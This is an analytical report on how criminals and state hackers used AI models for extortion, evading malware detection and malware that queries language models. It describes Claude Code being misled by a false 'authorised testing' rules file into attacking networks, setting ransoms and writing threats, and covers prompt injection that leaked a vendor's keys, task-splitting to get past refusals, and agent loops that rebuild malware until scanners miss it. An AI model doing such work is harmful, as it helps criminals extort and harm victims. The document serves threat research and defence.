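The extortionist GTG-2002 broke into networks, copied sensitive files and threatened to publish them. It did not encrypt anything, so it would have had no use for a kit like GTG-5004's. Anthropic, which opened its August 2025 report with the case, found that the actor had used Claude Code at nearly every stage of the attacks, including to help set the ransom and word the threats.

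### From stolen files to a ransom note

The actor gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions that falsely described the work as authorised security testing. Claude Code then scanned thousands of remote-access gateways for weaknesses, helped the actor get into networks and collected passwords there. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

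Claude Code also extracted thousands of individual records from the data the actor had stolen, including bank details, patient information and social security numbers. It analysed victims' financial data to work out how much to demand. In the ransom notes, the actor demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, although Anthropic also writes that demands occasionally exceeded $500,000.

The ransom notes appeared on victims' screens when their computers started up. Claude Code tailored each note to the victim, including exact financial figures, the number of employees, and threats of regulatory consequences specific to the victim's industry. Victims had 48 to 72 hours to respond before the penalties began to rise.

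Claude Code wrote what Anthropic calls "profit plans" for the actor's own use. Anthropic published a simulated example about an organisation that depends on donors. It compares four ways to make money: blackmail the organisation, sell the data to other criminals, blackmail the biggest donors one by one, or start with the organisation and sell the data if it refuses. The plan gives a revenue estimate for most of these options and a probability of success for the first.

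The published documents are simulations with the details removed, so they show what kind of advice the actor got but not how good it was. Anthropic writes that Claude calculated "optimal ransom amounts" but offers no evidence that a different amount would have earned less. The probability of success may have been invented, like the severity score that a model apparently made up for the zero-day exploit Google found.

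Another simulated document lists encrypting the victim's whole infrastructure and destroying its backups as possible next steps for the actor. GTG-2002 had good reasons not to use encryption. GuidePoint Security's *GRIT Q2 2026 Ransomware and Cyber Threat Insights* (2026) explains that encryption makes an attack costlier and easier to detect, and adds little pressure on a victim with good backups.

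### Disguising a tunnelling tool

GTG-2002 did need some malware. It wanted to use a publicly available tunnelling tool without alerting Windows Defender, the antivirus software built into Windows. A tunnelling tool carries network traffic through a connection that a firewall allows, so that an outsider can reach machines inside the network. Claude Code produced disguised versions of the tool and also wrote a new program for the same job that used none of the original's code libraries.

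When the first attempts at evasion failed, Claude Code suggested changes such as encrypting the readable text inside the program, adding code to frustrate analysts and giving the files the names of Microsoft developer tools. It also added fallback methods in case the main disguise failed.

Anthropic doesn't specify which version, if any, got past Defender, but the failures show that the actor was checking the program against real security software and bringing the results back to Claude. Anthropic's account of GTG-5004 includes no such test. None of the changes was a new technique, but an actor who can't write evasion code would normally have to stop after the first failure or pay someone for help.

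### Theft and demand in the 2026 cases

Anthropic's September 2026 report has more cases of extortion, but it mostly connects AI to the theft that came first.

The largest group of cases involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-50014. They took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and published it online to pressure the company to pay. They also reached an airline's systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. The affiliate who took the data of about 200 companies through their software provider also copied login tokens for more than 40 corporate networks in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of that copying.

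In another theft, Claude helped the attacker understand the systems of a software vendor with thousands of customers, create high-privilege tokens and build tools to export data in bulk. The attacker claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies for reporting security flaws while extorting them.

Anthropic does not describe a model setting a ransom or writing a threat for any of these affiliates. It mentions extortion only at the end of its outline of their methods, in a list of ways to make money that also includes reselling access and stealing funds directly. ShinyHunters was already known for large extortion campaigns, so its affiliates may not have needed advice on running one.

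The connection is weaker still for GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal who had attacked hotel booking and financial technology platforms. The actor took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and wanted between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. That is at least three times GTG-2002's usual maximum, but Anthropic does not make clear whether the actor expected the money from the victim or from buyers on criminal forums, and it does not link the price to AI.

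GTG-50020 later attacked AI companies. The actor planted instructions that caused one vendor's automated testing system to reveal its keys to several AI services, then used those keys to continue the attacks at the vendor's expense. A follow-on campaign hit roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. The actor was trying to reach an unreleased Claude model but never did. Anthropic mentions no ransom demand in this phase.

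In August 2025 Anthropic wrote that Claude made both tactical and strategic decisions for GTG-2002, including how to word the demands. Thirteen months later it concluded that humans had kept the decisions that mattered most to them, including those about making money from the results. GTG-2002 therefore looks like an exception among the cases Anthropic has published.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic's survey of 832 banned accounts, classifies only 2.8% of its observations as "impact", the category that covers extortion and other harm at the end of an attack. By contrast, 560 of the accounts had used Claude to develop malware. The survey may undercount help with extortion, since reading stolen files could fall under another category.

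### The same method outside Claude

Evidence from outside the AI companies suggests that other extortionists have adopted GTG-2002's approach. In July 2026, researchers at Cybernews found an unprotected server belonging to an affiliate of The Gentlemen, a Russian-speaking ransomware group. According to ETN's *AI-agentti murtautuu yritykseen neljällä dollarilla*, the server held 3.1 terabytes of data from more than 30 companies. An AI agent had done most of the work, without encrypting any files. It used the stolen material to write a "pressure report" on a victim, and it estimated how large a ransom the victim might pay.

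The agent ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, so these attacks would not have shown up in Anthropic's or OpenAI's records. it-daily's *Compromised GitLab credentials* reports that the server also held 86 AI-written scripts, each set up for a real victim. The model cost between 40 cents and $4 per company, not counting the servers or the stolen passwords the affiliate started with.

The Gentlemen's main operation, which does encrypt files, has also begun to publish automated reports on stolen data. LeMagIT's *The Gentlemen se met aussi à l'analyse des données volées par IA* describes reports on two victims. They sort the stolen files into categories and cite regulations that might apply in several countries. Two other groups, Titan and Settra, did something similar earlier. The Gentlemen's reports rely on file and folder names, which makes them much shallower than GTG-2002's analysis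 of financial data. They also include a timeline of the theft and some security advice, which are useful to investigators.

### What the model saved

Dale cannot program, but if he had a dental practice's files, he could find the patient records in a day or two and write a frightening letter about them without any help. Criminals were doing this, and negotiating payments, long before they had AI models. Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke The Gentlemen* describes a leaked negotiation in which the group asked for $250,000 and settled for $190,000. In another case, the group used data stolen from a British software consultancy to attack a company in Turkey, then mentioned the consultancy's role while negotiating to add pressure.

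For each victim, someone has to open the files, work out which ones matter and find out what the victim can afford. Dale could not easily do this for 17 organisations in a month while breaking into the next ones. A model can do the work for one victim in minutes, so most of what it adds to this part of the crime is labour and speed.

Claude Code may have supplied knowledge and language skills that GTG-2002 lacked. The stolen files included export-controlled documents from a defence contractor, and a criminal who knew nothing about export law might have missed their value. The actor also had Claude Code respond in a language other than English, apparently Russian, so the model may have supplied the fluent English in the threats. Neither contribution would count as novel under OpenAI's test, because a search engine could explain export controls and a criminal could hire a translator.

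The saving in effort can still make smaller victims worth attacking, although in Anthropic's view it leaves the possible payoffs "largely unchanged". A clinic with ten employees, for example, might once have escaped because nobody wanted to spend a day reading its files for a few thousand dollars. GuidePoint expects small victims to suffer losses more often. *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the company advises insurers and others to stop treating an attacker's effort as a limit on risk.

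Skilled criminals also use AI to save labour. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Affiliate Double-Crosses Operator to Steal Victim Funds* covers research by the security firm CloudSEK on Azazel, an affiliate of The Gentlemen who may own the server that Cybernews found. CloudSEK rated one of Azazel's attacks as well above the usual standard for an affiliate. Azazel used an AI coding assistant to send commands to a compromised machine, and cheated The Gentlemen by collecting ransoms through a separate leak site. Of these cases, this one comes closest to showing that victims paid an extortionist who used AI, but the article gives no amounts and does not connect the payments to anything a model wrote.

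### Did victims pay more?

No threat report shows that ransom payments rose because a model set the amount or wrote the note. Anthropic does not say whether any of GTG-2002's victims paid.

Firms that help victims respond to extortion have better figures on payments. TechRadar's *The end of ransomware?* reports that payments handled by one such firm, Coveware, averaged $376,941, with a median of $140,000, in the third quarter of 2025, when Anthropic exposed GTG-2002. A year later, the average was $1,025,278 and the median $400,000 (Coveware, *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails*, 2026), both nearly triple the earlier figures.

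That increase only returned payments in late 2026 to their level before GTG-2002 became known. In the second quarter of 2025, the average payment was roughly $1.1 million and the median about $400,000. Both then fell by about two thirds, and the 2025 figures above come from just after that fall.

Payments had been higher in between, averaging $1,880,612 in the second quarter of 2026. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) attributes the jump mainly to a few very large payments, many of them to the Silent Ransom Group. This gang phones law firm employees while posing as IT support, and sometimes sends people into the offices to copy files. *Silent Ransom Group Allegedly Extorted $207 Million Without Encrypting Files* (Paganini, 2026) puts its alleged takings at $207 million from 27 law firms in six months, or nearly $8 million per firm. That total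 may be wrong. *Leaked chats show Russian extortion gang sending ‘agents’ into US law firms* (Martin, 2026) reports that the analysis firm Chainalysis could link cryptocurrency addresses in the gang's leaked messages to known extortions, but could not vouch for everything in the messages.

Payment seems to depend more on the kind of data stolen than on how the attacker presents it. GuidePoint found that payments to ShinyHunters averaged about $600,000 per victim in 2026. Clop, another extortion group, named about 71 victims in a campaign that mostly yielded engineering files, and GuidePoint has not confirmed any payments. GuidePoint attributes the difference to stronger regulatory pressure on companies that lose customers' personal data. A model can help an extortionist find such data quickly if the victim has it.

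Other figures also provide little evidence that AI has made demands more persuasive. In cases involving only data theft, Coveware's clients paid 19% of the time in the third quarter of 2025 and 15% in the second quarter of 2026. Sophos' *State of Ransomware* (2026) found that the median payment had fallen by 62% over two years. The average payment in GuidePoint's data rose by 34% in a year, but that figure is based on about six payments.

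Extortion groups listed a record 2,830 victims on their leak sites in the third quarter of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026) offers AI as a possible explanation for a similar count. If AI is the cause, it could raise criminals' total income by increasing the number of attacks, even as each victim becomes less likely to pay. But the number of active groups also reached a record, and nobody has separated the effect of more groups from the effect of AI.

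A detailed, tailored demand might work against the extortionist. Coveware's *Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026) explains that data extortion was once very effective partly because victims doubted they could find out what the attackers had taken. A model's inventory of the stolen files removes some of that doubt. It may frighten a victim who had hoped the theft was minor, or reassure one who had feared worse. The inventory also can't prove the criminals will delete the data after payment. MIP Holdings, a South African technology company, paid The Gentlemen to delete stolen data, and the group later began listing MIP's clients on its leak site to extort them too.

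## How did models help malware avoid detection?

GTG-2002 extorted victims without encrypting anything, but it still needed tools that their security software wouldn't stop, so it had Claude Code disguise a tunnelling tool. Guru and colleagues surveyed banned Claude accounts and found that help with evasion was the most common kind of help, appearing in the activity of 84.4% of the accounts. About 65% had used Claude to disguise code or files, and about 55% to bypass, disable or tamper with security tools. These figures show the demand for evasion, but not how often the results went undetected.

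### How security software recognises malware

Antivirus software mainly looks for features of known malware. When analysts obtain a malicious program, they pick out something distinctive about it, such as a sequence of instructions or an odd piece of text. The antivirus company sends this pattern, called a signature, to its customers' machines, where the software checks files against it. NIST's *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops*, which the US standards agency published in 2013, describes this method as highly effective against known malware but much less effective against customised malware.

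A criminal can defeat a signature by changing whatever it matches, even if the program still does exactly the same thing.

EDR products check programs' behaviour as well as their signatures. A password stealer has to read the passwords stored in the victim's browser, however its code is written, so its behaviour is harder to disguise than its appearance. But behaviour is also harder to judge, because legitimate programs can act like malware. A backup program, for example, reads thousands of files in a few minutes, and a customer whose antivirus keeps stopping the backups will soon switch it off. Attackers take advantage of this by acting slowly, running their code inside trusted programs, or interfering with the security software itself.

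Evasion techniques eventually stop working because defenders find a copy of the malware and write a new signature for it. A malware developer can write a sound encryption routine once and use it for years, but has to keep updating the methods used to avoid detection.

In May 2025, police seized AVCheck and other services that had long sold help with avoiding detection. According to *AVCheck website used as an anti-malware detection tool deactivated*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), customers used one service to disguise their malware, tested it on AVCheck or a similar site, and deployed it only once it passed. A private testing site was useful because VirusTotal shares the files it receives with antivirus companies, so testing malware there gives those companies a sample. Dutch police called such services an "essential step in deploying malware", according to The Record.

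The U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* adds that investigators bought the services undercover and that court documents link those services to known ransomware groups.

Any claim that AI has undermined signature-based detection has to account for how weak signatures already were by 2013. In a guide published that year, NIST warned that ready-made kits had made it trivial for unskilled attackers to produce customised malware. If attackers could send a different program to every victim, NIST wrote, it was unsurprising that antivirus software could not keep up.

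### Experienced developers in a chat window

OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking developer who already knew how Windows works internally. The developer disguised malware as Crosshair-X, a popular tool that draws an aiming mark over a video game. The fake version, hosted in a public code repository, downloaded more malware that could steal players' passwords and login sessions.

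The developer was unusually careful with ChatGPT. They opened an account with a temporary email address, used it for one conversation about a small improvement to the code, then abandoned it and opened another. Each conversation revealed little about what the whole program did, so the developer must have kept track of the design and decided what to improve next. This is better evidence of skill than anything Anthropic published about GTG-5004.

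Most of the requests OpenAI describes were for ordinary repairs. ChatGPT helped fix a faulty web request, certificate errors, and the alerts that told the developer about each new victim. It also helped move the server that controlled the malware onto software fit for regular use. This work did not help the malware hide, but it is a large part of weaponization because malware that loses contact with its server is useless to its owner.

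Two of the developer's requests concerned evasion. One was for a way to load malicious code whenever a particular legitimate program started, and the other was for a way to add exclusions to Windows Defender. An exclusion makes the antivirus skip a file or folder, so malware stored there doesn't need a disguise. The malware had other evasion features. For one of these, the developer used a commercial product made to protect legitimate software, and none of OpenAI's examples connects ChatGPT with that feature.

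OpenAI thought ScopeCreep was probably in use because it was publicly available and some samples had appeared on VirusTotal. That puts it at the fourth step of evidence, deployment. OpenAI saw no sign of wide distribution and named no victims. It judged that the developer was trying to work faster, and that the attempt backfired. OpenAI's automated detection picked up the activity despite the throwaway accounts, and the company hosting the repository took it down.

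The Russian-speaking developer in OpenAI's October 2025 report, whose direct requests ChatGPT refused, took less care. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a small number of accounts that returned to the same code across conversations. OpenAI connected the accounts to criminal groups because the users had posted evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel for such groups. Many of the prompts required deep knowledge of Windows. Others were for routine tasks, such as generating passwords in bulk or automating job applications.

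Several of the components the developer obtained were meant to evade detection. ChatGPT wrote code that pads a program with instructions that do nothing, which changes its appearance but not its behaviour. It also helped convert programs into a form that can run directly in memory, where a scanner that only checks files on disk won't detect them. The developer also worked with ChatGPT on ways around the warnings Windows shows before running a downloaded program.

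OpenAI says outputs such as the padding code are "not inherently malicious". That is reasonable, since software companies also scramble their code to deter copying. The description is less convincing for some other items on OpenAI's list, such as code that replaces what a victim has copied to the clipboard. Thieves commonly use such code to swap a cryptocurrency address for their own just before the victim pays. ChatGPT helped with the clipboard code, although it refused to write a program that records keystrokes.

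The case stays at the second step because OpenAI could not see what happened to the code. The Telegram posts might raise it to the third, but OpenAI does not say that they contained anything ChatGPT had written. OpenAI found no novel capability, but that finding covers only what its own model supplied.

The Russian-speaking developer whom Anthropic caught in 2025 relied on a model more heavily. Claude helped build malware that took screenshots and sent them to its operator. The malware posed as Zoom or a cryptocurrency trading tool, ran its code inside other programs, and checked whether an analyst was examining it. Anthropic files the case under "no-code malware", although the developer understood assembly language, the notation closest to what a processor runs. The developer could probably have written much of this alone, but Claude saved them typing and debugging. Anthropic describes them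 returning to the code repeatedly to make it harder to detect and more reliable.

The samples that reached VirusTotal within two hours may be slightly stronger evidence of deployment than they first appear. An experienced developer has a good reason not to test there, because uploading malware exposes it. The files came from three countries, and may well have been uploaded by victims or by security staff who found them suspicious. Anthropic also says the developer appears to have targeted people through fake downloads, but it names no victims, so the case sits at the third step and perhaps the fourth.

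VirusTotal records how many scanners flag each file. Anthropic did not publish that number, which would have been fairly direct evidence of whether the evasion features worked, at least against scanners that don't run the program. Anthropic also did not say whether the developer had gained any new capability.

### Filler that looks like ordinary code

Hackers can also disguise malware with decoy code, which does nothing for the attack. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported finding large amounts of it, probably written by a language model, in CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, two programs that suspected Russia-linked hackers used against Ukrainian organisations. These cases are state-linked, but criminals can use decoy code for the same purpose.

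Google inferred the model's role from the code. CANFAIL's source contains comments, apparently written by the model, describing certain blocks as unused. Google's analysts concluded that the hackers had probably asked for inert code. LONGSTREAM is a downloader, a small program that fetches other malware. It is full of coherent code for administrative tasks unrelated to downloading, and it checks in 32 separate places whether the computer is on daylight saving time.

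The padding ChatGPT wrote for the October 2025 developer is meaningless, and an analyst can often recognise such padding as junk. Decoys like LONGSTREAM's are harder to dismiss because each block looks like something a system administrator might have written. An analyst has to work out which parts of the program matter, and software that judges a file by its overall content may find it mostly harmless. People could always write such filler by hand or copy it from legitimate programs, but that is tedious, and a model can produce pages of it in seconds.

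The decoys were carelessly made, however, and anyone who opens CANFAIL's source can read which parts to ignore. It is also unusual for a program to check for daylight saving time 32 times, so defenders could use the repetition as a signature. And the decoys don't hide the malware's behaviour, since LONGSTREAM still has to contact a server and download a file.

A skilled programmer would probably have deleted the comments, so the people behind CANFAIL may have lacked programming skill. In February 2026, Google described the group as possibly affiliated with Russian intelligence. Its targets included defence, military, government and energy organisations in Ukraine, and The Hacker News (2026) reports a growing interest in drone manufacturers and humanitarian groups. Security Affairs' *Suspected Russian hackers deploy CANFAIL malware against Ukraine* quotes Google's view that the group was "less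 sophisticated and resourced" than other Russian ones but had begun to "overcome some technical limitations" with language models. The group used the models to research targets, write deceptive messages and answer basic technical questions.

This group therefore seems to have learned something as well as saved time. Its questions were basic, so OpenAI would presumably not count the answers as novel. Google did not describe the skills of LONGSTREAM's users.

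Hackers used both programs in real operations, so both reached the fourth step. Google does not say whether the decoys helped any copy get past security software, and it calls AI-assisted obfuscation in general "often experimental".

### Agents that rebuild what scanners catch

The most automated case is GTG-20006, a Russian espionage operation described in Anthropic's September 2026 report. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the actor to Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments consider part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. The operators were professionals with their own tools, including two families of Windows malware, a kit for breaking into phones and a program for stealing passwords from browsers.

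AI agents checked whether security products detected any of this malware. When one did, the agents changed the program, rebuilt it and tested it again, and they were meant to continue until nothing detected it. The new version then went to a disposable server, ready for use against victims. The human operators mostly stepped in to adjust the written instructions the agents followed.

GTG-20006 followed roughly the same steps as AVCheck's customers, who disguised their malware, tested it and only then deployed it, but nobody had to read GTG-20006's test results or decide what to change. GTG-2002's process in 2025 was only partly automated, because a person reported each failure against Windows Defender to Claude Code, which replied with a suggestion.

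Some of GTG-20006's malware was also built to stop the victim's machine from receiving security updates. Rebuilding malware may hide the new version from scanners, but the old version remains on earlier victims' machines, where the next batch of signatures would expose it. Blocking the updates can keep the old version from being detected.

Anthropic concludes that AI "has inverted the cost back onto defenders". A new signature used to force attackers to spend time repairing their tools, but capable attackers can now get past it faster than defenders can write the next one. Anthropic adds "at least in theory", a necessary qualification because it gives no figures for how many times the agents rebuilt a tool, how long each round took or how long a rebuilt tool survived. Malware that passes a test may also fail on a victim's machine, where behaviour monitoring has more activity to analyse.

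The actor took mail from at least eight organisations, copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components, and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. This harm is the fifth step of evidence, but it belongs to the operation as a whole and not necessarily to the rebuilt malware. The actor got into email accounts mostly by tricking people into approving a sign-in through the provider's genuine login process, and entered the North African network with stolen credentials. Neither method depends on getting a malicious program past a scanner.

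Malware mattered more in the attacks on hotel guests. The actor took over systems at three or more hotel Wi-Fi providers and used them to send guests to pages offering malware for Windows, Android and iOS. It then used data from the guests' devices to choose further targets. Microsoft had described the same method in July 2026, so Anthropic is not the only source for it. But Anthropic does not say which of the programs used against hotel guests had been through the agents' cycle of checking and rebuilding.

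### From new knowledge to cheaper repetition?

| Case | Actor's prior skill | What the model did for evasion | Furthest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScopeCreep | Knew Windows internals | Helped with two features | 4: deployed |
| Russian-speaking developer (OpenAI) | Deep Windows knowledge | Wrote padding and other components | 2: model produced code |
| Russian-speaking developer (Anthropic) | Strong Windows knowledge | Did much of the coding | 3, perhaps 4 |
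| CANFAIL (suspected Russian state link) | Below other Russian groups | Wrote decoy code | 4: deployed |
| LONGSTREAM (suspected Russian link) | Not described | Wrote decoy code | 4: deployed |
| GTG-20006 (Russian state link) | Professional | Checked and rebuilt tools | 5, perhaps by other means |

Malware developers generally gained little new knowledge from models. The three who used chat already knew Windows well and mostly got code they could have written or found themselves. Only the group behind CANFAIL seems to have learned much from a model, and that was in 2026, so the cases do not show a shift from models supplying knowledge to models saving labour.

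The clearer change is that GTG-20006's operators had to do less for each new version than ScopeCreep's developer did. ScopeCreep's developer opened an account and explained a problem every time they wanted an improvement, whereas GTG-20006's operators set up a process once and corrected it occasionally. Neither gained anything by OpenAI's test of novelty, because every technique was available elsewhere. Anthropic's test includes speed, so by that test GTG-20006 gained a good deal if the agents worked as intended.

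It is less clear how much this would help an ordinary criminal. Intelligence services can pay programmers to rebuild malware continually. Dale could already buy the same work from HeartCrypt at $20 a file, so a newly disguised file every day for a month would have cost him $600. An automated process would help him only if it were cheaper or worked better.

A model might well hide malware better than a crypter because it can rewrite the program itself. A crypter changes only the wrapping, so security software can often recognise the program once it unpacks in memory. Police would also have no crypter shop to seize, although an AI company could still ban the account. Anthropic advises defenders to assume that any motivated actor has access to the capabilities in its September report, but it describes no criminal who ran a cycle like GTG-20006's.

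Ordinary criminals use models for evasion in general. Guru and colleagues found this use about as often among the lowest-risk accounts in their survey as among the highest-risk. A request to disguise a program is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous the person is. The riskiest users were set apart by their work inside a victim's network.

Faster rebuilding would shorten the time that each malware signature protects potential victims. Suppose defenders need ten days to find a new version of some malware and distribute a signature for it, and the attacker then needs five days to produce a replacement. The signature gives five days of protection, and the malware goes undetected for ten days out of every fifteen, or two thirds of the time. If agents cut the rebuilding to an hour, the signature would give only an hour of protection, and the malware would go undetected more than 99% of the time.

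Defenders could speed up too. If they also needed only an hour, the malware would again be detectable half the time, but few organisations install updates that quickly. The calculation also assumes the best case for the attacker, in which they learn of each detection at once and every rebuild succeeds.

Rebuilding malware helps attackers less if defenders detect something that a rebuild can't easily alter. Agents can rewrite a password stealer a hundred times, but every version still has to read the browser's passwords. To evade a rule that detects this behaviour, the attacker needs a different way to reach the passwords, and there are far fewer of those than ways to rearrange code. Finding one takes knowledge, and in these cases models supplied more labour than knowledge.

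Some evasion features create new behaviour that defenders can look for. ScopeCreep's developer wanted to add exclusions to Windows Defender, and GTG-20006's malware blocked security updates. An administrator can notice either change without having seen the malware before. In 2013, NIST was already recommending that organisations prevent users from changing their antivirus settings and continuously check that every machine's protection is current.

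NIST also described a stricter defence, in which a computer runs only programs on an approved list. Rewriting malware doesn't put it on the list, although malware that runs inside an approved program may still get through. But the computer will also block harmless software that nobody has approved yet. A bank can employ people to maintain the list, while a dental practice with one part-time technician will probably keep relying on antivirus software.

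## Does malware that calls a model really rewrite itself?

GTG-20006's agents rebuilt their malware before releasing it, so each copy that reached a victim was an ordinary program. Since mid-2025, security researchers have also found malware that contacts a model while running on the victim's machine. Most of this malware never changes its own code, though people often call it self-modifying. Of the families (groups of related samples) described below, only PROMPTFLUX has functions for rewriting itself, and the company that found it did not report any successful rewrites.

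A program usually reaches a commercial model through an API, an interface for software, and sends a key that identifies the account. Malware that does this normally carries both the key and a prompt. What it does with the reply varies:

- It replaces its own code with a version that the model has rewritten.
- It runs the reply as a new command or component, while its own code stays the same.
- It treats the reply as a decision and carries out the action that the model has chosen.

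A signature for a program's old version may stop matching if the program rewrites itself. If the program only fetches commands or decisions from a model, its file on disk stays the same, so a signature made from one victim's copy can still match the next victim's copy. But a scanner won't find the fetched commands in the file, because they only arrive once the program is running.

Malware that alters itself is decades older than language models. Akamai's *AI Malware* distinguishes polymorphic malware, which changes identifying features such as its encryption keys, from metamorphic malware, which rewrites its own code in each new copy. Mark Washburn's 1260, an early polymorphic virus, dates from 1990, and virus writers had metamorphic code by the end of that decade. These viruses carried a small routine that shuffled or re-encrypted their code by fixed rules, without an internet connection.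 A model can vary the code more freely than fixed rules can, but its changes may also break the code.

### PROMPTFLUX and the hourly rewrite

Google Threat Intelligence Group identified PROMPTFLUX in early June 2025. It is a dropper (a program that installs other malware) written in VBScript, an old Windows scripting language. It opens a decoy installer to hide its activity and tries to copy itself to removable drives and shared network folders. A module called "Thinking Robot" periodically prompts Gemini for code that antivirus software won't recognise.

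PROMPTFLUX's developer had disabled the function that would have updated the program with Gemini's code. The malware still saved Gemini's replies to a log file, perhaps so the developer could check their quality. Another version had a function called "Thinging" (apparently a misspelling) that told Gemini to rewrite the whole program every hour. Google describes those instructions but doesn't describe any rewritten copy that ran. Its summary table still calls regeneration PROMPTFLUX's "primary capability", though that describes only what the developer intended.

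An hourly rewrite is fragile. Each new version has to preserve the decoy, the API key and the instructions for the next rewrite, and a broken copy may be unable to request a repair. Suppose Dale infects 100 computers with such a program, and each rewrite works 99% of the time. After a day about 79 copies would still be running, and after a week about 18. Having the program test each version before switching to it would help, but Dale, who can't program, would have to write a reliable test.

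The rewriting could also make the malware easier to detect. Every version needs a working API key and has to contact Gemini, and a VBScript file that does so every hour would be unusual in most offices.

PROMPTFLUX was still an unfinished proof of concept. The samples Google examined could not compromise a device or a network, and Google found no sign that anyone had used them in an attack. Google could not link the malware to a known actor, but the file names, one of which contained the word "crypted", resembled the lures that financially motivated criminals use. Google disabled the accounts and other assets involved, and used what it had learned to make Gemini better at refusing such requests.

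### Commands written on the victim's machine

Russian state hackers went further with a simpler design. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, found malware in emails to government bodies. The attackers had used a compromised email account and posed as a ministry representative, according to *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025) from SSSCIP, the agency that runs CERT-UA. CERT-UA named the malware LAMEHUG. Google calls it PROMPTSTEAL, and MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026) lists both names for the same program. CERT-UA linked the attacks with moderate confidence to APT28, which it says Russia's special services control. Google makes the same attribution without qualification.

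PROMPTSTEAL is disguised as an image generator. While the user answers questions about a picture, it sends requests through the model-hosting platform Hugging Face to Qwen2.5-Coder, a Chinese coding model. The model returns Windows commands that collect details of the computer and copy documents from the user's folders. PROMPTSTEAL runs these commands without checking them and sends the results to the attackers.

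Google described this as the first malware it had seen query a language model in live operations, which puts it at the fourth step of evidence, deployment. Neither Google nor SSSCIP names anyone who lost documents.

The model gave APT28 little it didn't already have. The requests are fixed, and a Windows administrator could write the commands in a few minutes and put them straight into the program. The group may have used the model to hide the malware, since a scanner that examines the file finds requests in plain English where it might otherwise find suspicious commands. But the attack fails if the program can't reach Hugging Face or the model returns a faulty command. Later samples had additional disguises, so APT28 presumably thought that leaving out the commands didn't hide the malware well enough.

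QUIETVAULT steals software developers' login tokens for GitHub and NPM, two services for storing and sharing code. It then prompts any AI command-line tools already installed on the victim's machine to search for other secrets, so it needs no model account of its own. It publishes what it finds in a public GitHub repository, where the thief can collect it.

The victim's AI tool does the searching, so the attacker doesn't have to protect an API key or pay for the model. The tool may also find a password in an unexpected place, such as a note in a project folder, that a fixed search would miss. In its entry for QUIETVAULT, Google lists the malware as "observed in operations" but does not name an actor or victims or say how many secrets the AI search found. The ordinary token theft would work without a model, so QUIETVAULT's use in operations is weak evidence that the AI search succeeded.

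HONESTCUE, which Google first observed in September 2025, asks Gemini for the source code of a short program that downloads and runs a file. The malware could easily have included this code from the start. It compiles the code (turns it into a runnable program) with a legitimate Windows component and runs it in memory to avoid file scanners. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, the prompts would probably not look malicious to anyone who saw them without the rest of the malware, since legitimate installers also download and run files.

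Google's description suggests that this exchange worked, at least in tests. One of the prompts it published was only for a program that displays a greeting, which a beginner might use to check that the parts work together. All the samples came from a single VirusTotal submitter, with small changes from one to the next. Google concluded that an individual or small group with modest skills was probably still at the proof-of-concept stage, and it reported no victims.

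Google's May 2026 edition describes HONESTCUE in one passage as requesting VBScript to modify itself. This appears to be a mix-up with PROMPTFLUX, because a table in the same edition lists PROMPTFLUX under modification and HONESTCUE under payload generation, as the earlier reports do.

### The ransomware that came from a university

On 27 August 2025, the Slovak security company ESET announced that it had discovered the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock (ESET, 2025). ESET had found Windows and Linux versions on VirusTotal. The program sent fixed prompts to a freely available OpenAI model and ran the scripts that the model returned. These scripts could list a victim's files, copy selected ones to the attacker and encrypt them. ESET had not seen PromptLock in an attack and said from the start that it was probably a proof of concept or unfinished work.

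The samples came from researchers at New York University. CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed 'PromptLock'* reports that Md Raz, a doctoral student and the lead author of the team's paper, said they had uploaded their prototype to VirusTotal during final testing. ESET knew only that the uploader was in the United States. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* says ESET learned where the samples came from two days after its announcement. In its public correction, dated 3 September, ESET (2025) maintained that the samples were still the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. That may accurately describe the technology, but no criminal was involved.

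Raz was pleased with the accident, and told CyberScoop that presenting the code as "in the wild" had led to widespread coverage. The episode also shows that a sample on VirusTotal may have been uploaded by its own author.

The prototype in *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) gathered information about the machine, picked out sensitive files, chose an attack, and wrote a ransom note. The researchers tried it on a simulated personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller, with ten sets of files for each. Every set had ten sensitive files among a few hundred harmless ones. They compared two sizes of the same open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run.

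| Task | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the planted files | 98% of files | 98% of files |
| Identifying the sensitive ones | 69% of files | 63% of files |
| Extracting their contents | 10% to 40% of runs | 90% to 100% of runs |
| Writing correct encryption code | Every successful run | 1 of 8 successful runs |

The larger model scored badly on extraction mostly because it refused to print private data. In one run the model refused, but the program still encrypted nine of the ten sensitive files and left a less personal ransom note. The researchers worded each task as a legitimate request, never gave the model the whole plan, and used no jailbreak.

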